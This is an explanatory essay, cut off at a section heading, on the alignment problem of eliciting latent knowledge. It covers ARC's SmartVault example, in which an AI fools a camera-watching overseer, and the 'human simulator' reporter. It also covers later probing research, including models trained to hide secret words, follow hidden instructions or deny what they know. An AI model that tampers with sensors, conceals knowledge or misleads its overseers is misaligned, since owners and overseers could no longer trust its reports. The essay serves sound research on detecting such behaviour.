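# Has the broad use of "eliciting latent knowledge" helped or harmed alignment research?

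## The problem as the Alignment Research Center set it in 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The aim is to get an AI system to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because it is in the system's internal computation and may never appear in its ordinary output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leading language-model alignment work at OpenAI, named the problem in December 2021.

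ARC wanted a worst-case solution, meaning a way of training that yields honest reports however the system works inside. Other researchers have since used "eliciting latent knowledge" for the looser aim of finding methods that usually recover such knowledge from existing language models, and judging those methods by experiment. Whether this broader use has helped or harmed alignment research depends partly on what ARC asked for, and ARC's wording allows more than "worst case" suggests.

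### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault. The building has many sensors and moving parts that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

The core of the system is a predictor. Given the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video that the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch and rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many possible action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

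This procedure selects for videos in which the diamond looks safe. With simple plans, such as dropping a robber through a trapdoor, a diamond that looks safe is safe, but a plan too complicated for a person to follow can make the diamond look safe when it isn't. It might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or make the camera show a false image while the real stone leaves the building. Either plan would get a top rating. The search keeps whatever scores highest, so it will keep a tampering plan if it comes across one, even if nobody designed the system to cheat.

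The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but objected that a sophisticated enough system might get round any set of sensors, and that the owner would in effect be in an arms race with the vault's own AI.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's correct forecast of the video. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about the theft. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learned how the theft worked.

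ARC wanted answers only to plain questions of this kind, and called the restricted task "narrow" elicitation. It excludes borderline questions, such as whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch counts as a real strawberry. Cotra confirmed in ARC's discussion thread that the problem still covers a theft even if people can't understand the method, as long as they can understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone.

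### Two reporters with the same training score

ARC's opening proposal was to add a part to the predictor, called the reporter, that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Nobody has reliable answers for the hard cases, so developers train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious to a person watching, then collect people's answers about what happened and train the reporter to match them. They hope that it will go on answering honestly in situations that people cannot follow. Later researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

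Christiano and colleagues found the hope plausible at first sight. To show how it could fail, they supposed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". Training could then produce either of two reporters.

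The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond and gives the human term for its location. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude on seeing them, and answers with that conclusion.

Training cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. The human simulator answers a question *q* with *h*(*q*), the answer a person would give, and the direct translator answers with *t*(*q*), the answer that follows from the predictor's own model of the vault. The loss is the total penalty for gaps between the reporter's answers and *h*(*q*). The training set holds only situations that people understand, so *h*(*q*) = *t*(*q*) throughout it, and both reporters have a loss of zero. They differ only on questions where a person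 would be fooled, which the developers left out because they had no answers for them.

That is the favourable case, in which the people who label the data make no mistakes. If they make one, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. ARC set this complication aside because there seemed to be several ways to reduce errors in the data, and concentrated on the case where the two reporters do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which reporter would emerge, and that this was reason enough to look for a better strategy.

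### The builder and the breaker

ARC ran the 2021 project as a game between two players, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which is a conceivable way for the predictor and the people to reason, and the builder says what reporter the strategy ought to produce there. The breaker then looks for a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may reply that the test case is implausible and ask for more details, hoping to find a contradiction. If the test case survives, the builder needs a new strategy.

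To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew better. The scenario does not have to be likely. Nobody at ARC expected a real neural network to be one large Bayes net, but a predictor could work that way without breaking any law of logic or physics, so a strategy that fails in that case is rejected. One such case is enough because the builder claims that the strategy gives honest answers however the predictor works.

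Suppose the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlookers now makes mistakes in training. For example, if there are a hundred software flaws to exploit and the operator uses number 9, an onlooker may think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and miss it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person who checks all hundred. This reporter scores as well as the direct translator in training but still misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

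The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people such facts. The breaker replies that a network may learn some kinds of knowledge through training with far less computation than any process people can follow. ARC required a solution to use only a little more computation than ordinary training, so the assistants may never be able to teach people everything the network knows.

Next the builder penalises complicated reporters, because translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a whole person. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, but simulating the human does not, so eventually the simulator is the simpler reporter. Christiano and colleagues tried several more penalties and found none that worked in every case, though some of the breaker's wins were less clear-cut. For example, they could not rule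 out that some cleverly chosen dataset would make honesty the faster policy when slow reporters were penalised.

The Center gave two main reasons for working this way. First, a method that is safe with AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Second, its researchers could reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

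One can fairly object that a single counterexample shouldn't settle the matter, because it also matters how often a strategy fails. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) separates several motives for assuming the worst. A misaligned AI that searches for holes in a safety check will find even a rare one. Training does not search for ways to cause harm, so if it could in principle produce a dangerous model, what matters is how often it does. The essay also describes a motive like the cryptographer's, who assumes an eavesdropper on every message because a scheme that survives that assumption will also survive milder conditions. ARC's method fits this last motive best. On that view, a win for the breaker shows that a strategy lacks a general guarantee, but not how often it would fail with real systems. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest that ran into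 early 2022, says the failures "may or may not come up in practice".

The Bayes-net story isolates the part of ELK that ARC called *ontology identification*. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to represent the world, and the task is to match the AI's concepts to human ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, had worked on this problem for years. Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches too messy for anyone to describe, and they did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

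### Two standards of success

An invented example shows how the strict aim differs from the loose one. Suppose the owner of a vault asks a reporter 1,000 questions. People can check the answers to 950 of them, but the other 50 concern plans that involve tampering no person could detect. The table compares three reporters, assuming the predictor is never wrong. The third makes occasional careless mistakes on questions of every kind.

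| Reporter (invented figures) | Right on the 950 checkable questions | Right on the 50 with undetectable tampering | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 950 | 50 | 100% |
| Human simulator | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Careless reporter | 903 | 47 | 95% |

The human simulator and the careless reporter have the same average accuracy, but the careless reporter would catch nearly every theft that people miss, while the human simulator would catch none. A tester who had only the 950 checkable questions would wrongly rank the human simulator higher, because it answers all of them correctly. The 95% figure also overstates how accurate the human simulator would be in use, because the vault's search procedure favours plans that look good, which makes the cases it always gets wrong more common.

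A method meets an *average-case* standard if it usually gives right answers on a chosen set of questions and models. How meaningful this is depends on which questions and models are chosen. An experimenter who knows the truth about the 50 hard questions and scores them separately will see that the method scores zero on them.

ARC's *worst-case* standard is stricter and covers models as well as questions. Christiano and colleagues defined worst-case ELK as the search for a training method that makes an AI disclose its knowledge "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", where SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual procedure for training neural networks. Suppose a strategy produces the direct translator with 99 kinds of predictor and the human simulator with a hundredth. Under ARC's rules the strategy fails, because the breaker only has to describe the hundredth predictor, even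 though an experimenter averaging over all hundred would call the result excellent.

### Where the worst case enters the text

The 2021 text mostly suggests that the bare name "eliciting latent knowledge" does not include this stricter standard. In the opening lines Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the predictor to "report its latent knowledge of off-screen events", and they attach no condition about worst cases. They introduce that condition when they describe what ARC hopes to achieve and the reasons for its approach. When they mean the strict problem, they usually write "worst-case ELK".

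Elsewhere ARC uses the bare name in ways that would make little sense if it meant the strict problem. It describes optimists who expect ELK to be easy because training on easy questions may work, and one appendix explains how ARC would approach ELK in practice. The contest announcement calls ELK unsolved "in the worst case", a qualifier that would be unnecessary if the name already implied it. ARC also presented ELK as an open problem within a plan for solving alignment in the worst case, where "worst case" describes the plan rather than ELK itself.

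The appendix that states the problem formally complicates this reading. Given a model and a way of training it, a solution must supply a modified model and training procedure that need about the same computation and do about as well at the original task. When someone asks the new model a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. This requirement seems to cover every question, though the appendix doesn't mention every conceivable model. Christiano and colleagues add that one clear example of a knowingly wrong answer is compelling evidence against a proposal. The human simulator in the invented example fails this test despite its 95%. The appendix on narrow elicitation limits which questions count, but proposals are still tested by searching for a single clear failure among them.

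By ARC's original wording, a researcher who studies one existing language model is still working on ELK, but one who reports average accuracy on questions that people can check leaves out something that even the unqualified statement requires. This is an inference from the text; Christiano and colleagues set no rule about who may use the name.

ARC was more open to experiments than its method might suggest. It wrote that even some of the simplest approaches "have not been thoroughly explored", and thought these would play a part in any practical attempt at alignment with the systems of the day. It also expected that extending a solution from toy cases to messy real systems would probably involve experiments. The report's appendix on practice begins with *ensembling*, which means training many different reporters and distrusting any plan that even one of them flags, since a human simulator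 should flag only what a person would flag. A footnote adds that, given time, ARC would run experiments to learn when and where each method works, including trials that pair weaker training data with overseers new to the method. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) has since tested easy-to-hard methods and ensembling on datasets built to be difficult. Ensembling sometimes helped, but no technique did well reliably.

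In its methodology section, ARC still placed experiments after a strategy had survived the game on paper. Christiano and colleagues also argued that the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the problems that worried them, so waiting for evidence could mean waiting until it was nearly too late. The simple strategy of training on easy questions lost the game in the first round. Testing it on a real model is work that the practical appendix invites, but it skips the step that the methodology section puts first.

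Christiano and colleagues considered the title "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other alignment researchers, some of them at MIRI, they chose a new term that would mean more to people who think mainly about machine learning. In the footnote explaining this choice, they also wrote that a problem stated this broadly probably brings in many other difficulties, and that focusing on "ontology identification" might have been more productive.

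## How the name came to cover other work

ARC chose the name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) with machine-learning researchers in mind, and within a year experimenters were borrowing it. At first they were careful to distinguish their work from ARC's problem. In 2022, for example, a forum commenter described a forthcoming paper by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt as an "empirical attempt to do something similar to ELK".

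Others soon dropped that distinction. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, published in December 2022, uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an output. Burns and colleagues gave a language model each question twice, once with "yes" appended and once with "no". They trained the probe to label one version true and the other false, without giving it the correct answers, and called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). EleutherAI, a research group that took up the method, called it an "unsupervised ELK probing method" in a blog post.

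Five shifts separate ARC's problem from most of the later work under its name:

- from every conceivable model to the models that researchers tested
- from a model that knows more than people to one whose answers people can check
- from a training strategy to a probe that reads activations
- from what the model knows to what is true
- from a model that misleads by accident to one that its makers trained to hide something

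A paper can make some of these shifts without the others, and some shifts take the work further from what ARC wanted than others do.

### Which models, and which questions

ARC's rules required a strategy to work for any predictor the breaker could describe, but experimenters can only test models that exist. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, went further than most by asking whether probing methods carry over from one kind of network to another. They compared a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a recurrent network of similar size, and fine-tuned models of both kinds on a set of question-answering tasks. A method that works on both is more likely to work on a new kind of network than one that works only on transformers. ARC's breaker could still describe another kind of network on which the method might fail,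 and no number of experiments would rule that out.

Moving to checkable questions matters more, because ELK is meant to deal with a gap between what the model knows and what people know. According to an answer to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2022, ARC hoped to train AI systems to propose actions that people like. If the overseers know everything the model knows, "this is just RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. ARC wanted ELK for cases in which the model understands something that the overseers do not.

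Experimenters need the right answers to score a method, so they can't test it on questions that nobody can answer. Instead, they usually use questions they can answer and treat some of them as if people couldn't check the model's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" is in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on their own models, explained that prompts with "Alice", where the model answers correctly, represent situations in which people can tell whether a model is truthful, while prompts with "Bob" represent situations in which they can't. The researchers train a probe on Alice's prompts and test it on Bob's. They also train on easy questions and test on hard ones, since people may be unable to check a model's answers to the hard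 ones.

The researchers know every answer, but the probe gets no labels from Bob's side. This is much like scoring the 50 undetectable thefts separately in the invented vault test, and it is a reasonable way to look for a human simulator. It does not cover the case where the model has concepts people lack. A person wrote and could answer every question in these datasets, so none of them corresponds to the attack that relied on a fact about transistors unknown to any human.

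### A probe in place of a training strategy

ARC asked how to train an AI to give honest answers. In the quirky-models paper, ELK "aims to find patterns in a capable neural network's activations" that track the true state of the world. Paulo and colleagues wrote almost the same sentence, in which ELK "aims to locate patterns" that point to the truth even when the AI's output is misleading. Belrose co-wrote both papers. Both definitions are about inspecting an already trained model. Read literally, they would exclude the kind of training method ARC had asked for.

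A probe can be seen as a very small reporter, and training one on easy questions in the hope that it works on hard ones follows ARC's own opening proposal. The main difference is scope, because a probe scores one kind of statement, while ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question put to it in ordinary language.

ARC had also considered reading activations directly. In an appendix on related work, Christiano and colleagues imagined finding a single neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and looking at it instead of training the model to answer questions about diamonds. They wrote that approaches to ELK based on interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, are "extremely closely related" to those based on fine-tuning. If one neuron represents the answer, either approach should find it fairly easily.

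They argued that ELK and interpretability are both hardest when a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. A reporter complicated enough to find the concept might also be complicated enough to make it up. Interpretability researchers would need rules for choosing between competing interpretations of the same network, and anyone who could write those rules in full would have a plausible solution to ELK.

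Some more recent work again treats ELK as a training problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes ELK as extracting what a model knows when its outputs give incomplete information, and repeats ARC's contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator. The method attaches to each training example a description of the evaluator who judged it, including the evaluator's flaws. When people later use the model, they give it a description of an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, the evaluator partly rewards the model for agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a one-digit addition problem. This flawed evaluator stands in for the limits of human oversight, although anyone can check the sums. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, also defines ELK as designing a training strategy.

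### Knowledge and truth

ARC wanted to know what the model knows, and the model can be wrong. If the vault's predictor mistakenly concludes that the diamond is safe, a direct translator will honestly report that it is safe, and the report will be false. Both the quirky-models paper and Paulo and colleagues instead name the truth as the target, and experimenters generally score a method by how often it gives the correct answer.

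Suppose a language model has learned from an old guidebook that a town has one bridge, and the town has since built another. A probe that accurately reads the model's belief will be marked wrong for answering "one", while a probe that answers "two" because of an unrelated cue will be marked right. A probe's score on a dataset therefore depends on how much the model knows, how well the probe reads that knowledge, and how often the probe is right for other reasons. The quirky models reduce this problem because they answer correctly when "Bob" is absent, which is some evidence that they have the knowledge. That evidence is weakest on the hardest questions, where the model is most likely to be ignorant.

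Descriptions of ELK began to shift from knowledge to truth early on. ARC's contest announcement of January 2022 asked for honest answers to questions where the right answer is unambiguous "and known by the model". *Consider trying the ELK contest*, an essay published as the contest opened, shortened this to getting an AI to "tell the truth" in a contrived situation. In July 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* presented ELK to a wider readership as part of the effort to make AI truthful, and called it a "technical report / contest / paradigm". Some readers seem to have objected, as the posts that LessWrong files under ELK include one from November 2022 titled ["For ELK truth is mostly a distraction"]. Christiano and colleagues had already listed *truthful AI*, a proposed family of norms against AI systems that deliberately misrepresent reality, as a related problem,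 and described ELK as an attempt to remove one obstacle to it.

In the cases ARC used to reject strategies, the distinction between what is true and what the model knows makes no difference. ARC had no formal definition of knowledge, but it gave some informal signs that a model knows a better answer than the one it gives. One is that the model does its original task much better than it would if the better answer were false. The vault's predictor shows this sign when it correctly forecasts a tampered video, so the theft is real and the predictor knows about it. Truth and the model's knowledge differ on questions where the model is ignorant or mistaken, and any large set of factual questions will contain some of those.

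### Models that hide something

Nobody trained the SmartVault's predictor to deceive, and a human simulator misleads the owner only by imitating people. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that their questions concern "objective properties of the outside world", and that no one has to decide whether the AI is "lying".

ARC expected that a full solution would have to handle models that deliberately conceal things. It tentatively divided ELK into two difficulties, ontology identification and *learned optimization*, which arises when training produces a model that searches for ways to reach some goal. Nearly all of the 2021 report is about ontology identification. In the report's practical appendix, ARC warns that its suggested methods would almost certainly break down on large enough models that search in this way.

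Later definitions put more emphasis on concealment. EleutherAI's blog post describes ELK as the search for a reliable way to get information out of AI systems "even when the AI is incentivized to conceal it from us". In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 versions of an open language model to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Each version had its own word, which appeared nowhere in its training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints. The researchers then tried to recover the word, both by prompting and by examining activations. They cited ARC's 2021 report for approaches that others had only "hypothesized", and proposed to test such approaches by experiment.

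The Taboo models are hard to question because the researchers trained them to refuse to reveal their secrets. The secrets are common English nouns such as "smile" and "dance", so, unlike with ARC's predictor, nobody has to translate the model's concepts into human ones. Getting past the refusal could be useful if future models keep secrets, but it is little evidence of whether a reporter can put an unfamiliar concept into human terms.

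Later that year the same group gave the task its own name in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds a model that follows encoded instructions while refusing to reveal them, and another that acts on the user's gender while denying that it knows it. It defines "eliciting secret knowledge" as discovering knowledge that a language model has but does not state by default. This term fits these experiments better than ELK does.

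The older name came back in October 2026. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) defines ELK as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. This definition makes the knowledge gap explicit again but also requires the model to be misaligned. It would exclude a vault predictor with no aims of its own, attached to a reporter that had merely learned to imitate people.

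### The definitions side by side

The table paraphrases nine later descriptions of ELK and related tasks alongside ARC's. The last column covers changes in the experiments as well as the wording.

| Source and date | The task as described | What shifts from ARC's problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues, December 2021 | Training a predictor to report what it knows about events off camera | Nothing; this is the starting point |
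| Forum comment on the coming CCS paper, 2022 | Something similar to ELK, pursued by experiment | Models tested replace all conceivable models |
| EleutherAI's project page, undated, after CCS | Recovering what systems know when they know things we don't | Wording keeps the knowledge gap; the work builds on CCS, so it tests particular models and uses probes |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, December 2023 | Finding patterns in activations that track the true state of the world, above all where people can't easily check | Models tested; probe; truth; models trained to give wrong answers; gap simulated with checkable questions |
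| Review of the CCS paper on LessWrong, about January 2024 | Discovering knowledge without labels, as an "empirical, average-case" form of ELK | Models tested; probe |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Locating patterns in activations that point to the truth when the output misleads | Same shifts as the quirky-models paper, on two kinds of network |
| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | Recovering what a model hides from its operators | Models tested; checkable answers; models trained to hide |
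| Cywiński and colleagues, October 2025 | Discovering what a model knows but does not say, under the name "secret knowledge" | Same shifts as in May, with a new name |
| Harris and colleagues, August 2026 | Extracting a model's knowledge when its outputs give incomplete information | Models tested; checkable answers; training strategy kept |
| Finke and colleagues, October 2026 | Extracting information from a misaligned model that knows more than its overseer | Deliberate withholding becomes the standard case; knowledge gap kept |

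None of these descriptions after 2021 includes the worst case, but many still include the knowledge gap. Even where the experiments use questions with known answers, the quirky-models paper mentions cases that are hard to verify, and Paulo and colleagues say the main difficulty of ELK is finding patterns that generalize to questions "whose answers we can't verify".

Some papers also credit ELK to work that came after ARC's report. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a model that processes video, treats ELK as a field devoted to finding patterns in activations and cites Burns and colleagues for it. *MechELK* (2026) wrongly states that Mallen and colleagues "formally introduced" ELK in 2023 and proposed CCS. ARC had named the problem two years earlier, Burns and colleagues proposed CCS, and Mallen worked on the quirky models. A reader who followed that citation would think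 that ELK began as a probing task. The original sense is still in use, though. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) cites ARC's report for the worry that a capable model's outputs need not reflect its beliefs.

### Where the qualified names came from

The phrase "worst-case ELK" comes from ARC's 2021 report, where it appears in a section heading. The report also has an appendix on approaching ELK "in practice", and others soon picked up that contrast. LessWrong's topic page for ELK lists a March 2022 post called "Some ways ELK could still be solvable in practice".

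"Empirical" became part of the name later. In the 2022 forum comment, the word describes an attempt that resembles ELK, rather than ELK itself. LessWrong's look back at the posts of 2022 included a review of the CCS paper that uses the full phrase "empirical, average-case" ELK. The review was probably written around the turn of 2024, since it discusses a critique of CCS that appeared on the forum in mid-December 2023, and a note on the review is dated January 15. People may have used the phrase earlier in conversation or in less prominent comments.

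The reviewer also wrote "(worst-case) ELK" when guessing that the strict problem is very hard. ARC had used "worst-case" in 2021 to describe how ambitious its goal was. Two years later, a reader of the experimental literature needed the term to specify ARC's version of the problem.

### Is the loose sense a misuse?

Defenders of the loose sense can point to ARC's opening question, which sets no condition about worst cases, and to ARC's appendices, which discuss interpretability-based "approaches to ELK". Christiano and colleagues write there that these approaches differ from ARC's work mainly in method. ARC sought solutions that hold however the predictor works, while interpretability researchers typically study existing systems and try to scale up what they learn. If these more empirical approaches still count as approaches to ELK, then ARC did not reserve the name for its own method.

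In ordinary usage, too, people seldom restrict the name of a problem to attempts to solve it completely. A programmer whose software finds short delivery routes on most maps is working on the travelling-salesman problem, even if the software sometimes misses the shortest route.

However, ARC's standard of success was always narrow, since a single case of failure was enough to rule out a proposal. The comparison with delivery routes is also flawed, because anyone can measure a route and compare it with a rival's, whereas users cannot see the failures that ELK is about. The human simulator gets every checkable question right, so good average results on those questions may be no evidence of how a method does on the questions that gave rise to the problem.

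This objection applies to some uses of the name much more than others. Work that tests methods on existing models and scores them by averages is still work on ELK if the test includes questions that would expose a human simulator. The quirky models meet that condition at least in a simulated form, since a probe that merely imitated the model's outputs would fail on Bob's prompts. On the answer given in December 2022, a test lacks the feature that distinguishes ELK from ordinary training on human feedback if it uses only questions the overseers can already answer and holds none back to stand for the ones they can't. Calling that work ELK seems a misuse of the name, however well the method scores.

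Defining ELK as the search for patterns in activations builds in the answer, because it assumes that such patterns exist in a form a probe can find. ARC regarded that as the easy case and did not know whether real models would be that simple.

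## What the experiments tested and found

In experiments, a simple probe trained on labelled examples can often detect what a model knows. The results are much less reliable without labels, which is when ELK matters most. The evidence comes mainly from contrast-consistent search (CCS), studies of "quirky" models, and Anthropic's recent work on methods that need no labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

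A clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer, so the probability that "yes" is right and the probability that "no" is right should add up to one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used CCS to look for a probe whose outputs meet this condition, which can be checked without knowing the right answers.

The two versions of a question, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", are a *contrast pair*. The most obvious difference between their activations comes from the last word, so Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation. They hoped the remaining difference within a pair would mostly reflect which version was true.

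The probe turns the activations for each version into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other part is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Without it, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and get a loss of zero. The table shows the calculation for four invented outputs.

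| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A confident "yes" and a confident "no" have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Training can sort the statements into two groups, but it can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups against the test set's answers and kept the better one. They described a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and", but for simplicity did not use it in their evaluations. A method meant to need no labels therefore used one bit of information from the labels of each test set. Keeping the better score also means that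 no probe can score below 50%, and even a useless one will tend to score slightly higher.

Burns and colleagues tested six language models of the time on 10 datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. Half the answers in each dataset were "yes". CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for asking the model directly. For the 67.2% score, the researchers adjusted the model's threshold so that it gave each answer half the time; without that step it scored 62.8%. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on nine of the 10 datasets. A probe trained with the right answers scored 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model directly and training with labels.

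The four-point gain varied by model. CCS beat direct questioning by nearly 13 points on T5 but lost to it by about two points on RoBERTa. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording, and a probe trained on one task usually worked on others. For example, a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets.

ELK is about models whose answers are false, so better accuracy on ordinary questions is of limited interest. To imitate false answers, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, expecting the model to continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models. But with UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

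The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues reported that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to copy mistakes. They did not test CCS on a model that lies, because they knew of no way to do so.

### Objections to CCS

The rule for choosing between the two labellings made it unclear how much CCS had learned. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained probes with random weights. Under the same rule, they averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors fivefold, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

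Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time forbidding the new probe from using the directions that earlier probes had found. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, banning the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. CCS had found one of at least 20 candidates for the model's idea of truth. Burns answered that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that 20 directions are equivalent for practical purposes if they all sort statements the same way. That reply is fair for the tested questions, but the probes might disagree on questions that nobody can check, just as ARC's two reporters do.

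Another of Roger's measurements undercuts the reasoning behind the method. On new questions, the trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. They were often right even though they did not satisfy the consistency property that was supposed to lead them to the truth.

The consistency term also added little. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method on the same contrast pairs, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues agreed with an earlier observation that much of the performance came from the contrast pairs. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent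 methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does favour something like consistency, though, because the difference between two numbers is largest when they are far from zero and opposite in sign.

The same paper proves that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. When the number is even, the probe answers "yes" by giving 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version. When it is odd, the probe does the reverse. The two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

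The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe, the simple kind CCS uses, can compute them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Every unsupervised method fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the added word.

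Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so crude, so they next added the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

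In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for texts about companies and were right about everything else, though the probes differed only in their random starting points. PCA stayed accurate in this case. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that none of this proves that the probes tracked a character's beliefs. In the test with Alice's stated opinion, for example, a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words in the prompt matched.

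Probes trained with the right answers did well in all these experiments, so the knowledge was in the activations and the unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues expected methods with stricter consistency conditions to have similar trouble, because representing what different political groups or cultures believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are consistent too.

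That argument applies directly to ELK in the strict sense. An onlooker who believes the diamond is in the vault also believes it is not missing, so a human simulator satisfies the CCS loss as well as a direct translator does. The letter-counting probe resembles a move by ARC's breaker because it is a bad reporter with a perfect training score. Burns and colleagues had not claimed to solve that problem. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one.

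The 2023 experiments showed what happens when researchers make something other than truth the most prominent feature in the data. They gave little idea of how often this occurs in real data, which is what matters for the loose sense.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a fix for CCS that groups the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to remove distracting features before the probe is trained. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the CCS search as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no iterative training, and reported performance similar to that of CCS.

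### The quirky models

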